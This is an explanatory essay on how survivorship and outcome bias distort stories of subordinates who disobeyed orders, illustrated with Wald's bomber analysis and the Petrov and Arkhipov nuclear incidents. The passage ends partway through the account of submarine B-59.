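# Survivorship bias in stories of subordinates who disobeyed

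## How true stories can add up to a false picture

A small number of people are famous because they departed from an order or a procedure and so prevented a disaster or won a victory. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a missile alarm false in 1983. Many writers credit Vasily Arkhipov, another Soviet officer, with stopping the launch of a nuclear torpedo from the submarine B-59 in 1962. Stories like these are collected in anthologies such as Stilwell's *9 troops who became heroes after they disobeyed orders*, where most of the nine had some reason for disobeying other than the order being illegal. The stories also shape teaching. The British Army's *The Intelligently Disobedient Soldier* takes the phrase "intelligent disobedience" from a book by Ira Chaleff and describes defying an order as a kind of moral courage that demands careful thought.

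A deviation is any departure by a subordinate from an order, rule or set procedure, whatever its motive or result. A collection of stories about deviations can give a false picture even if every story is true. Someone who has read about nine soldiers who disobeyed and became heroes knows that disobedience can end well, but not how often it does. That frequency, counted across all cases including those nobody tells, is called the base rate. The nine stories contain no information about it because the compiler picked them for their endings. Picking cases by how they ended is called selection on the outcome.

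### Wald's missing aircraft

Selecting cases by their outcome is a deliberate choice, but a sample can be skewed in the same way without anyone choosing. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter, when passing it is related to what is being judged. The usual illustration is a Second World War story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In the popular version, American officers want to armour their bombers where the returning planes have the most holes. Wald tells them to armour the places with the fewest, because planes hit there did not come back.

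In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of the bomber story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour, and his group mostly answered the technical question it had and left the decision to the military. Casselman later learned of a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis that supports the core of the story, which is that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits and Wald reasoned from the hits that were missing. The familiar picture of a bomber covered in dots is modern, and a caption in War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald’s Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives* dates the idea for it to 2005.

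The memoranda are less dramatic than the legend and more useful. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through an invented raid. Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four, which makes 202 hits in all. Wald assumes that enemy fire caused every loss and that each hit leaves a plane flying with the same probability, q, however many it has already taken. The 68 planes that came home with one hit are then only a fraction q of the planes that took exactly one, the 29 with two hits are a fraction q², and so on. Dividing each count by its fraction restores the original numbers, and these must add up to the 160 planes that did not come home untouched:

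68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so an average hit has about a 15% chance of bringing down a plane. Wald compares each part's share of the holes with its share of the plane's surface to find which hits are dangerous.

| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
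| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

If shots land evenly across a plane, about 27% of the holes in returning planes should be in the engines. Only 19% are, because many of the planes hit there never came back. Multiplying the overall chance of surviving a hit, 0.85, by the ratio of the two shares (0.193/0.269) gives the chance of surviving an engine hit, 0.61. The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit there is far less likely to bring down the plane.

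Wald's analysis depends on the surface areas, and he says explicitly that data from the returning planes could not have supplied them. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first. The enemy's guns may never hit the second area, or every hit there may bring the plane down, and the returning planes would look the same in both cases. Wald proposes using information from outside the sample, either about how the guns scatter their fire or from trials with dummy bullets. Hero stories are like the returning planes, and for most kinds of deviation nobody has the equivalent of the surface areas.

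### From the event to the story

Disobedience can prevent harm (counting a battle won as a defeat prevented), cause harm, or change nothing, compared with what would have happened had the person complied. Cases where it changes nothing are easy to forget, such as when a technician skips a check on a valve that was sound anyway, or a sentry leaves the post on a night when nobody comes.

Any of these events has to pass through several filters to become a published story. Somebody has to learn how it turned out, which is unlikely when nothing happened. A witness has to survive and be free to talk, and a rash attack tends to kill the people who saw it begin. If the event was secret, the secrecy has to lapse. Then someone has to think the story worth retelling, and luck plays a large part in that. Wald's own papers are an example. According to Casselman, Wallis came across them in a box while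 moving house and gave the box to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. DePoy judged most of its contents not worth keeping and saved only the package by Wald. No outside publisher had ever issued Wald's memoranda, although analysts had used his method on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

The last filter is how the act is labeled. A departure from orders may be admired as "disobedience" if it ends well, but if it ends badly, investigators are more likely to classify it as pilot error, negligence or crime. An author who later searches for stories of disobedience will not find the cases classified that way.

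A summary of Jerker Denrell's research (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004) describes how organisations promote managers who perform well and remove those who do not, which leaves few failed managers for others to observe. An ambitious junior who copies the risks that senior managers took may not see that other people took the same risks and failed. Something similar may happen among officers, with bold subordinates whose gambles failed seldom writing memoirs.

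The recording rate for a kind of deviation is the chance that a case of it passes every filter and becomes publicly known as a story of disobedience. Small differences at each filter compound. If there are five filters, a kind of deviation with a 90% chance of passing each one reaches the public in 59% of cases, while one with a 60% chance does so in 8%.

### The arithmetic of the record

Given the recording rates, the composition of the record follows. Let G, H and N be the shares of deviations that prevent harm, cause harm and change nothing, and let r with the matching letter be the recording rate of each. Then:

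share of good outcomes among recorded cases = (G × rG) ÷ (G × rG + H × rH + N × rN)

The equation has the same form as the one Wald used for hits on planes. Kinds of deviation replace parts of the plane, and the recording rate replaces the chance of getting home. The numbers below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| Kind of deviation | Number of cases | Recording rate | Recorded cases | Share of the record |
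|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | 20 | 50% | 10 | 67% |
| Causes harm | 80 | 5% | 4 | 27% |
| Changes nothing | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | | 14.9 | 100% |

In this imaginary world, 2% of deviations prevent harm and four times as many cause it. But someone who read every published case would find that about two thirds ended well. No historian has made anything up, and each of the ten heroes did prevent a disaster.

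Only the ratios between the recording rates matter here. If every rate were ten times lower, there would be one or two stories instead of fifteen, but the expected proportion of good ones would still be 67%. So collecting more stories the same way doesn't reduce the bias. Searching for the kinds of cases that are rarely recorded would help, for instance by using a complete log of one unit's departures from procedure over a fixed period, written before anyone knew how they would turn out.

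Wald's warning about the two areas also applies here. Suppose a second imaginary world has only 149 deviations, of which 100 prevent harm, 40 cause it and 9 change nothing, and 10% of each kind are recorded. The expected record is again ten good cases, four bad ones and about one that made no difference. The same books are therefore compatible with a base rate of 2% and with one of 67%. Neither an enthusiast for disobedience who cites the books nor a sceptic who has only the formula can rule out the world that contradicts their view.

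The bias can also make deviation look worse than it is. Accident investigators work backwards from a wreck or an explosion, so their files hold the deviations that did damage. If they record 50% of the harmful cases in the first world and 0.1% of all the others, their files contain 40 deviations that did harm, 0.9 that changed nothing and 0.02 that prevented harm. About 98% of the recorded deviations are then harmful, against a true 8%. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, note in passing that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Someone who learned about deviation from accident reports would conclude that rules should hardly ever bend, with as little justification as the reader of hero stories has for their conclusion. Pooling the two collections does not cancel the errors. If no case appears in both, about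 18% of the combined cases prevented harm, nine times the true figure.

### Judging a decision by its result

A list of every case of disobedience would remove survivorship bias but not outcome bias, which is judging the quality of a decision by its result instead of by what the person could know at the time. Outcome bias can make a lucky gamble look like good judgement even when the list includes the gambles that failed.

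Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to test whether people judge a decision by how it turned out. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students' average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Each student saw both versions, spaced well apart, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which should have shrunk the effect. Across all the matched pairs, the students still rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%.

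Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If the physician knew things that the students did not, a death is a reason to suspect that the risk was worse than it looked. Baron and Hershey accept this, and it matters for historical cases, where an officer on watch often knew more than any later reader. To try to close that gap, they gave the students the probabilities, and in the third experiment they replaced medicine with money and used a fair roulette wheel to decide the result. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 (on a scale from −30 to 30) if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

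That experiment also had a result that bears directly on stories of averted disaster. Some of the imaginary players took the certain $200 and then found out what the gamble would have paid. The students rated this choice 9.3 when the gamble would have won and 15.1 when it would have lost, so they were judging it by an outcome that never happened. If the effect carries over from small bets to wars and reactors, which nobody has shown, then the worse the catastrophe a narrator says would otherwise have happened, the wiser the hero will seem.

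The second experiment examined whether outcomes draw attention to the arguments that fit them, so that a death makes the risk of surgery seem more important. This explained only part of the effect. The students might also have taken "bad decision" to mean a decision with a bad result, so in the fourth experiment the researchers asked them whether outcomes should count and analysed only the ratings of those who said they should not. The bias shrank to about 3 points on the 60-point scale but remained statistically significant.

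In the fifth experiment, 111 members of a class each read one version of a story in which another student could win $20 by drawing a red card from one of two decks. One deck was ordinary, and the other had an unknown mix of colours. In some versions, the student tried the unknown deck first, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a losing black card, which suggested a poor deck, but not after a winning red one. Readers still rewarded luck. When the student had won both times, 13 readers became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

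These were small groups of students, but the basic finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The study used a single scenario, so it is weak evidence about other settings, though Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, call the tendency pervasive and cite work that found it in judgements about ethics. Most of Baron and Hershey's students thought that outcomes were irrelevant but were influenced by them anyway, whereas most people in the larger sample seem to think that outcomes ought to count. If that view is common,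 people praise successful deviations deliberately rather than through inattention, and reminding them to judge the decision itself may not change much.

### Three questions for each case

The biases act at different points, so anyone studying a famous case needs to ask separately whether the subordinate deviated from orders, what the deviation changed, and which comparable cases are missing. The answers can differ widely, as a lesser-known example shows. John "Jack" Hinton, a New Zealand sergeant, won the Victoria Cross, the highest British and Commonwealth award for valour, for attacking German gun positions on the waterfront at Kalamata in Greece in April 1941. According to the official citation, he attacked after an order to retreat to cover. *Defiant heroism or wilful disobedience?* (2024) examines the ethics of the act and includes enough of the history to ask all three questions.

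Hinton may not have disobeyed anyone. Nobody knows who gave the order to take cover, or whether that person outranked him. His superior, Major Archie MacDuff, had started the local counterattacks. Hinton had also overheard a brigadier talk of surrender, and had insulted him and threatened him with court-martial. But the brigadier may have been talking about the next morning, and may not have been speaking to Hinton.

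One of the men who fought beside Hinton called his part in the attack the turning point, and the Germans on the waterfront had surrendered by 11 p.m. However, several other parties were attacking at the same time, and the Allied headquarters did not have the codewords it needed to signal the ships for evacuation. The Germans had accepted the surrender of the Allied force by 6.30 the next morning. A useful measure of what the attack changed is the counterfactual share, the probability that compliance would have led to the harm the person is credited with preventing. That probability may have been substantial for the deaths of men under the German guns that night, but it hardly matters for the loss of Kalamata, which happened anyway.

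The missing cases are other soldiers who ignored an order to take cover. Hinton was shot in the abdomen and survived, and officers in a prison camp urged a doctor who had met him during the fighting to recommend him for the medal. A sergeant who did the same thing and died early in the attack would probably appear in the records as a casualty. Hinton's act also has to be compared with acts of the same type. He took an initiative, meaning he did something that was not ordered or was forbidden, so his case belongs with other unauthorised attacks. Refusing to carry out an order goes wrong in different ways and has different witnesses, so counting cases of one type reveals little about the other.

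## Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet missile alarm of 1983

When a computer warned of incoming American missiles, Petrov reported the alarm as false. In the popular version of the story, the rules obliged him to confirm the attack, and his refusal prevented a nuclear war. It is less clear that he broke a rule, and there are good reasons to doubt that a war would have followed if he had confirmed the attack.

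### The night at Serpukhov-15

Hoffman (2010) gives the fullest reconstruction in *The Dead Hand*, a history of the end of the arms race. Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, more of an engineer than a soldier. On most days he worked as an analyst, fixing faults in the early-warning system's software, and twice a month he commanded an operations shift to stay familiar with the system. He worked these shifts at Serpukhov-15, a secret station south of Moscow that received data from satellites watching the American missile fields. The satellite system, Oko ("Eye"), could detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, which gave the leadership ten or twelve minutes more warning than ground radar alone. The military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was ready, and told Petrov and his colleagues to overlook its shortcomings for the time being.

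A satellite usually picked up 15 to 20 objects of interest, and a computer compared each one with the known characteristics of a rocket flare. On this night satellite number 5 picked up more than 30. It was watching missile fields as they passed from daylight into dusk, which the operators knew was a difficult time of day. The satellites also carried a backup optical telescope, but its images were so dim that viewers had to sit in a darkened room for two hours beforehand.

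At 12:15 a.m. a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the detection as highly reliable. Petrov ordered the staff to check the system, which would take ten minutes, and looked at the telescope data, which showed no missile. A single missile made little sense to him because he thought American safeguards made an accidental or unauthorised launch unlikely, and he had been trained to expect a nuclear war to begin with a massive strike. Before the checks were complete, he telephoned the duty officer at the headquarters above him and reported a false alarm. The officer accepted this without asking for a reason.

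The two men were still on the line when the system reported a second launch, then three more. The panel now showed "missile attack", and the system automatically sent a signal to higher levels of the military. Petrov told the duty officer again that the alarm was false. The radar stations had detected nothing, but it was probably too early for them to do so. Thirty years later, in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he put the odds of a real attack that night at 50-50 and said that he had relaxed only after 23 minutes, when no missile had arrived.

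Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, inferred a likely cause from the alignment of the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun close to the autumn equinox. High clouds over the base could then have reflected far more sunlight than usual into the satellite's infrared sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted further launches. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a Soviet commission reportedly reached the compatible conclusion that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

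### What his post required

Petrov could not have launched a missile. He ran one sensor system, and only people several levels above him could order a retaliation. He also could not have kept the alarm to himself, because the system passed it up the chain automatically.

The BBC nevertheless says that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and calls this a breach of his instructions and a dereliction of duty. Later, the same article says he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. So he did report, and if he disobeyed at all, it must have been in what he told them.

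Accounts of Petrov's duty differ. Forden and colleagues write that his centre had to validate satellite warnings and forward those it had validated, in which case rejecting a bad warning was part of his job. According to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), the duty officer had to report every alarm to the main warning centre, which would check it against other sensors, and analysing the situation was not one of his duties. On this description, he obeyed by telephoning and overstepped his role by offering a judgement.

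Petrov's own interviews come closest to describing real disobedience. He told the BBC that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readings, and that the observers who saw no missiles were only a support service. According to a Knight Ridder interview that the Sun Journal carried in December 2004, Petrov had written the emergency protocol himself and knew he should tell his superiors at once that the country was under attack. But he also told the BBC that the decision rested with the duty officer, and that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting a strike. None of these accounts quotes the instructions word for word. If the instructions bound him to the computer's readings, he deviated from them by refusing to give a required confirmation, but if they left the judgment to him, he was doing his assigned job.

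The reaction of his superiors fits the second reading a little better. He received a reprimand for gaps in his logbook but not for the judgement itself. He had not kept the log during the alarm because he had the intercom in one hand and the telephone in the other. According to RFE/RL, his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, which never came. This is weak evidence about the rules, because the army had its own reasons to keep the matter quiet. In a 2004 interview quoted in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, Petrov pointed out that rewarding him would have drawn attention to the people responsible for the faulty system. He also believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. In Shuster's *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017), Petrov called talk of heroism nonsense and said that he had been doing his job.

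### Details that change between interviews

The PIR Center, a Moscow research organisation that works on nuclear policy, published the most hostile examination of Petrov's testimony. In it, a graduate of the centre's internship programme finds that Petrov changed his story on three points and concludes that he was trying to embellish it.

Petrov's interviews differ on the role of the monitor operators, who watched the telescope images. In some he said that he was not allowed to use their information, and in others that the lack of a sighting helped him decide. Both statements can be true, because an officer might take account of evidence that the rules tell him to ignore. The BBC interview describes more or less that.

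Accounts also differ on whether Petrov's control post had a red button. Petrov told a Russian newspaper that it had one, under a sealed metal cap, with no wires attached. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, told a writer for the PIR Center that Serpukhov-15 had never had a button. No published document settles which account is right, but under either one, Petrov had no button that could launch anything.

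The third is why he left the service. Petrov at various times mentioned his wife's illness, the logbook and the commission's search for a scapegoat. According to the PIR Center's account, which cites no source for this, the army discharged him for disclosing the incident without permission. That is hard to believe because the first public mention of the incident came in 1993, from a general, and Petrov had left the military in 1984, according to the Knight Ridder interview. He went to a technical division that worked on satellites, and retired in 1993 to look after his wife. Petrov's explanations may also concern different events, since a reprimand, a transfer and a retirement can each have a separate cause.

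The article is a polemic that calls the media coverage "rude, but very efficient propaganda" and bases its main factual corrections on a single exchange of letters with Lata. It repeats Lata's description of the satellite system as still on trial and outside the control loop, but Podvig writes that the military had formally accepted the system for service in December 1982. The article also describes the night as routine, which is hard to reconcile with a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence.

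The accounts contain more inconsistencies than the article lists. Petrov told Shuster in 2015 that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. In an Associated Press interview that year, published in The Times of Israel as *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, he said that he had had no time to think about that and was only trying to decide whether the computer was reliable. Hoffman describes a shift of about a dozen specialists, while the Knight Ridder interview describes a room of 80 technicians and 40 officers. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* (2004) reports one launch followed by five more, for a total of six. Hoffman says the shift started on the evening of 26 September, which puts the alarm on the 27th, while most other accounts put it just after midnight on the 26th.

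Discrepancies like these are common when a man retells a story for twenty years through interpreters and editors. They are a reason not to rely on Petrov's account of his exact motives or of the rules. The main events are better supported, because his former commander and later Russian histories also describe a serious false alarm in 1983. Podvig thinks the danger was much smaller than the popular story suggests, but he sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account of the night.

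### What would have had to happen before a launch

Podvig studies Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. In a 2022 post on his Russian Nuclear Forces Project and in the longer 2025 paper, he argues that Petrov deserves praise but did not avert a war. He bases this argument on the steps between a confirmed alarm at Serpukhov-15 and a Soviet launch.

1. The command centre of the early-warning army accepts the alarm. This army also ran the radars, so it had evidence that didn't come from the satellites.
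2. The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces accepts it.
3. The General Staff accepts it, and its duty officer connects the political and military leaders in a conference call.
4. The leaders agree to issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes it possible to transmit one.
5. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
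6. The leaders decide to retaliate and issue the launch order.

Podvig thinks somebody in the first three steps would probably have recognised the error. If nobody had, the most drastic result he thinks plausible is the preliminary command. His paper cites evidence that Soviet leaders might have held back even after a single nuclear explosion, on the assumption that it was an accident.

The fifth step follows from a Soviet choice in the late 1960s. A government commission considered launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report missiles in flight, before any of them explode. It preferred what planners called a deep second strike, absorbing the attack and retaliating with whatever survived. American missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet geography also kept the radars from detecting an attack early enough for a considered decision, and in Podvig's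 view the satellites did little to change that. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving towards launch under attack, in which surviving Soviet missiles are fired while American ones are still arriving. That would have been faster, but the order to fire still depended on detecting explosions.

This is a stronger argument than the one about the number of levels. Several headquarters can all believe the same wrong data, but sunlight on clouds over Montana cannot cause a nuclear explosion in Russia. If the rule about explosions was real and the leaders would have followed it, the counterfactual share for a nuclear war is close to zero, whatever Petrov said on the telephone.

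### Reasons to think the danger was greater

Not everyone accepts that the rule existed. Blair (2014), a former American missile launch officer who became a specialist on nuclear command, writes that the Soviets followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, and calls the policy accident-prone. Podvig was once less sure. His 2000 article with Forden and Postol describes the launch arrangements of the time as unclear and the incident as "all but disastrous". In the 2025 paper, he accepts that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning, though he thinks doing so would have been extremely risky.

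Soviet leaders were afraid that year. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. Yuri Andropov, the general secretary, was suffering from kidney failure and feared a surprise attack that would kill the leadership before it could respond. The KGB's Operation RYAN was looking for signs of American preparations for war. The CIA's *The 1983 War Scare* recounts that in February 1983 Moscow sent its foreign stations a secret cable saying the task had acquired "an especial degree of urgency". The cable is better evidence of fear than public speeches because, according to the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum*, the Kremlin also exploited the war scare for domestic political purposes.

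In an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*, General Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the missile forces, said that officers worried most about the general secretary taking too long to decide. Exercises had shown that the leaders needed at least three or four minutes. During a NATO exercise that November, about half of the regiments with mobile Pioneer missiles moved to field positions, compared with at most a tenth normally. Asked what Andropov would have done in a surprise attack, Yesin said that he could only speculate. But he began his answer with news of a launch, rather than an explosion, and was confident that Andropov could have used the briefcase that authorised nuclear weapons.

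Yesin was mostly describing the threat from the Pershing II, an American missile that could reach Moscow from Europe in six to eight minutes. NATO was still preparing to deploy it in September. The alarm at Serpukhov-15 concerned missiles from the United States, which by Yesin's own estimate would take 30 minutes to arrive, so there was more time to check the alarm.

Even leaders willing to launch on warning might have wanted more than one kind of warning. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Soviet nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radars to confirm an attack. In Podvig's account, they would have waited for explosions. Under either account they would not have launched, because no missiles were coming. Petrov's call could have prevented a war only if the Soviet Union was ready to fire on satellite data alone, from a system that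 had been in service for less than a year and that its own operators distrusted.

Even so, the evidence does not rule this out. Podvig notes that there are hardly any documents on Soviet nuclear accidents and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The lack of evidence he reports for the General Staff preparing to act therefore counts for less than it would if the archives were open. In 2022 he called it certain that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, but also wrote that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. In 2025 he called it likely that somebody would have recognised the false alarm. He still ruled out a launch. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

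### Why a small probability can still matter

If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the chance of war could have depended heavily on whether the levels above him made their mistakes independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three levels misses the error 10% of the time and that leaders who receive an uncorrected alarm launch 10% of the time. If the levels err independently, the chance of war is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If whatever fools one level fools all three, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100.

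Suppose also that the war would kill 100 million people. The expected deaths are the chance of war times that number. The second row of the table assumes the leaders are a hundred times more cautious, to allow roughly for the chance that Podvig is right about the posture.

| Chance that leaders launch on an uncorrected alarm | Levels err independently | Levels err together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000; 10,000 expected deaths | 1 in 100; 1,000,000 expected deaths |
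| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000; 100 expected deaths | 1 in 10,000; 10,000 expected deaths |

The levels' errors were probably partly independent. The early-warning army had radars, which clouds over Montana could not set off. But all the levels would have received the same satellite data, and a confirmation from Petrov, who knew the software as well as anyone, would have given each of them the same bad reason to believe it. Even a modest probability of joint error accounts for most of the risk. If there is a 10% chance that the levels err together and a 90% chance that they err independently, the first row gives a chance of war of about 1 in 900.

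So Petrov's judgement could have been very valuable even if confirming the alarm would almost certainly have led to nothing. In most cells of the table, it saves thousands of lives on average, even though the chance that a confirmation would have led to war is at most 1 in 100. The calculation cannot show that the real probability was as high as any of those in the table, and any invented probability will look important if it is multiplied by a large enough number.

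If the missiles had been real, Petrov's report of a false alarm would have deprived the leadership of some warning time, and historians might now describe him as the officer who disregarded a highly reliable detection because of a feeling. The Soviet posture of waiting for explosions before firing makes his call less important, but it also makes that possible mistake less serious, because losing a few minutes of warning would matter less. As far as anyone knows, he did not base his decision on this, but it makes reporting a false alarm at 50-50 odds easier to defend than it looks, even without knowing the outcome.

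### How the story became public

Petrov kept silent for ten years, partly because he thought the system's failure was shameful for the army. Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence units and been Petrov's superior, disclosed the incident in a Russian military history journal in 1993. Petrov told the Associated Press that if Votintsev had not spoken out, he would have forgotten the night like a bad dream. According to Lata, nobody ever formally declassified the incident, but officers in the 1990s felt free to talk about such things.

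Western attention grew slowly. Forden and colleagues called Petrov one of the unsung heroes of the Cold War in 2000, and newspaper interviews followed in 2004. The Association of World Citizens gave him an award in 2006, and he won the Dresden Prize in 2013. A film about him, *The Man Who Saved the World*, came out in 2014. He died in May 2017, but his death did not become widely known until about four months later.

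The story became simpler as it spread. Hoffman writes that the General Staff would have made the key decisions and that Petrov's part was to report. But Hunt, reviewing *The Dead Hand*, writes that Petrov decided within ten minutes whether to launch a counterattack, and credits his "conscious disregard for standing protocol" with probably saving tens of millions of lives. *The Man Who Saved the World*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, also says he acted "despite protocol". The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* adds that he lost promotions and had to change posts because he had embarrassed his superiors. Petrov denied that anyone had persecuted him and said that he went on commanding shifts. He told an interviewer in 2004 that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

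### Soviet alarms without a famous officer

False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, according to accounts that Podvig cites. On 13 January 1978, a unit commander at a radar station in the Far East demonstrated the system to a visiting senior party official by running the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a system treated the path of an American missile, which the operators used for calibration, as a real attack. *C3I False Alarms* lists other warnings, including those on 12 August 1981, when equipment on a Soviet satellite interfered with the radar near Murmansk, and on 25 December 1982, when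 noise from the sun affected two radar stations.

In each of these false alarms, someone on duty decided that the warning was wrong. Podvig's account does not name them. Their judgements may have been easier than Petrov's, or their alarms less convincing, but nobody has compared the cases closely enough to say. Petrov's case also differs in the public record because in 1993 a general wrote about that night, and a reporter later found Petrov at home and willing to talk.

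These alarms are useful evidence about the levels above Petrov. In 1978 the army command centre, the first of the three, caught an error that had already reached the top, though with little time to spare. Survivorship bias limits what can be learned from this, because if all the levels had failed and a war had followed, few people would be left to record it. The bias has less effect on evidence about the steps before a launch, because an unnecessary preliminary command would have killed nobody and left many witnesses. If false alarms had often got that far, some trace of it would probably have surfaced by now. Podvig reports that neither the 1978 nor the 1979 alarm activated the launch procedure.

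An incident in the mid-1970s provides something close to the complete record of deviations that hero stories lack. A technical fault sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Of about thirty centres, only one, at division level, carried it out. The rest recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. The division that obeyed provides rare direct evidence of what compliance would have led to, which was a unit on alert for no reason. Thirty units going on alert together might have been more dangerous. But on the evidence available, almost every commander disregarded an order received in proper form, and doing so made very little difference.

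## Vasily Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 was carrying a nuclear torpedo, and its captain could not reach Moscow. In the popular version of the story, three officers had to agree before the captain could fire the torpedo at the American ships hunting him, and Vasily Arkhipov refused when the other two wanted to fire. The danger was probably greater than in Petrov's case, since Petrov was several headquarters away from anyone who could launch a missile. But the evidence that Arkhipov refused anything is weak.

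The story became widely known through a conference in Havana in October 2002, on the fortieth anniversary of the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that gets government documents declassified, helped organise it. Its director, Thomas Blanton, told The Boston Globe that the lesson was "that a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world". Michigan Public (2022) was still quoting him twenty years later.

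### The hunt

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Bay, near Murmansk, on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet Union planned a naval base. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy knew that Soviet submarines were approaching but did not know they carried nuclear warheads.

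After President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October, American ships and aircraft tried to make the submarines surface and identify themselves. The signal to surface was four or five practice depth charges, each about as powerful as a hand grenade. The US government sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but it is unclear whether the captains saw it. Drent (2003) writes in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, had received it from Moscow by radio. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders said in interviews that they never got the message. A captain who knew the signal would have had less reason to mistake the explosions for an attack.

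John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer USS Beale at the time, said in Havana that his crew resented having to use only practice charges. According to a Guardian report that the National Security Archive carries, they stuffed live hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart deep in the water and the grenades exploded next to the submarine's hull. Inside B-59, the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting from the heat and carbon dioxide.

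### Who saw what

Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old officer, led a team on B-59 that intercepted American radio messages. In his written account, published in English by the National Security Archive as *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the crisis happened underwater. After about four hours of explosions, one felt stronger than the rest. Savitsky, exhausted and out of contact with the General Staff, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to ready it. He shouted that the war might already have started and that they would die but sink all the American ships. Then, in Orlov's words, Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath". He consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not say what either man advised.

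Ryurik Ketov, who commanded the submarine B-4, told Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive in 2012 that the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. In his account, as summarised by the Archive (2022), Savitsky and Arkhipov had gone up to the conning tower, where low-flying aircraft dazzled them with searchlights and seemed to be shooting at them. Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

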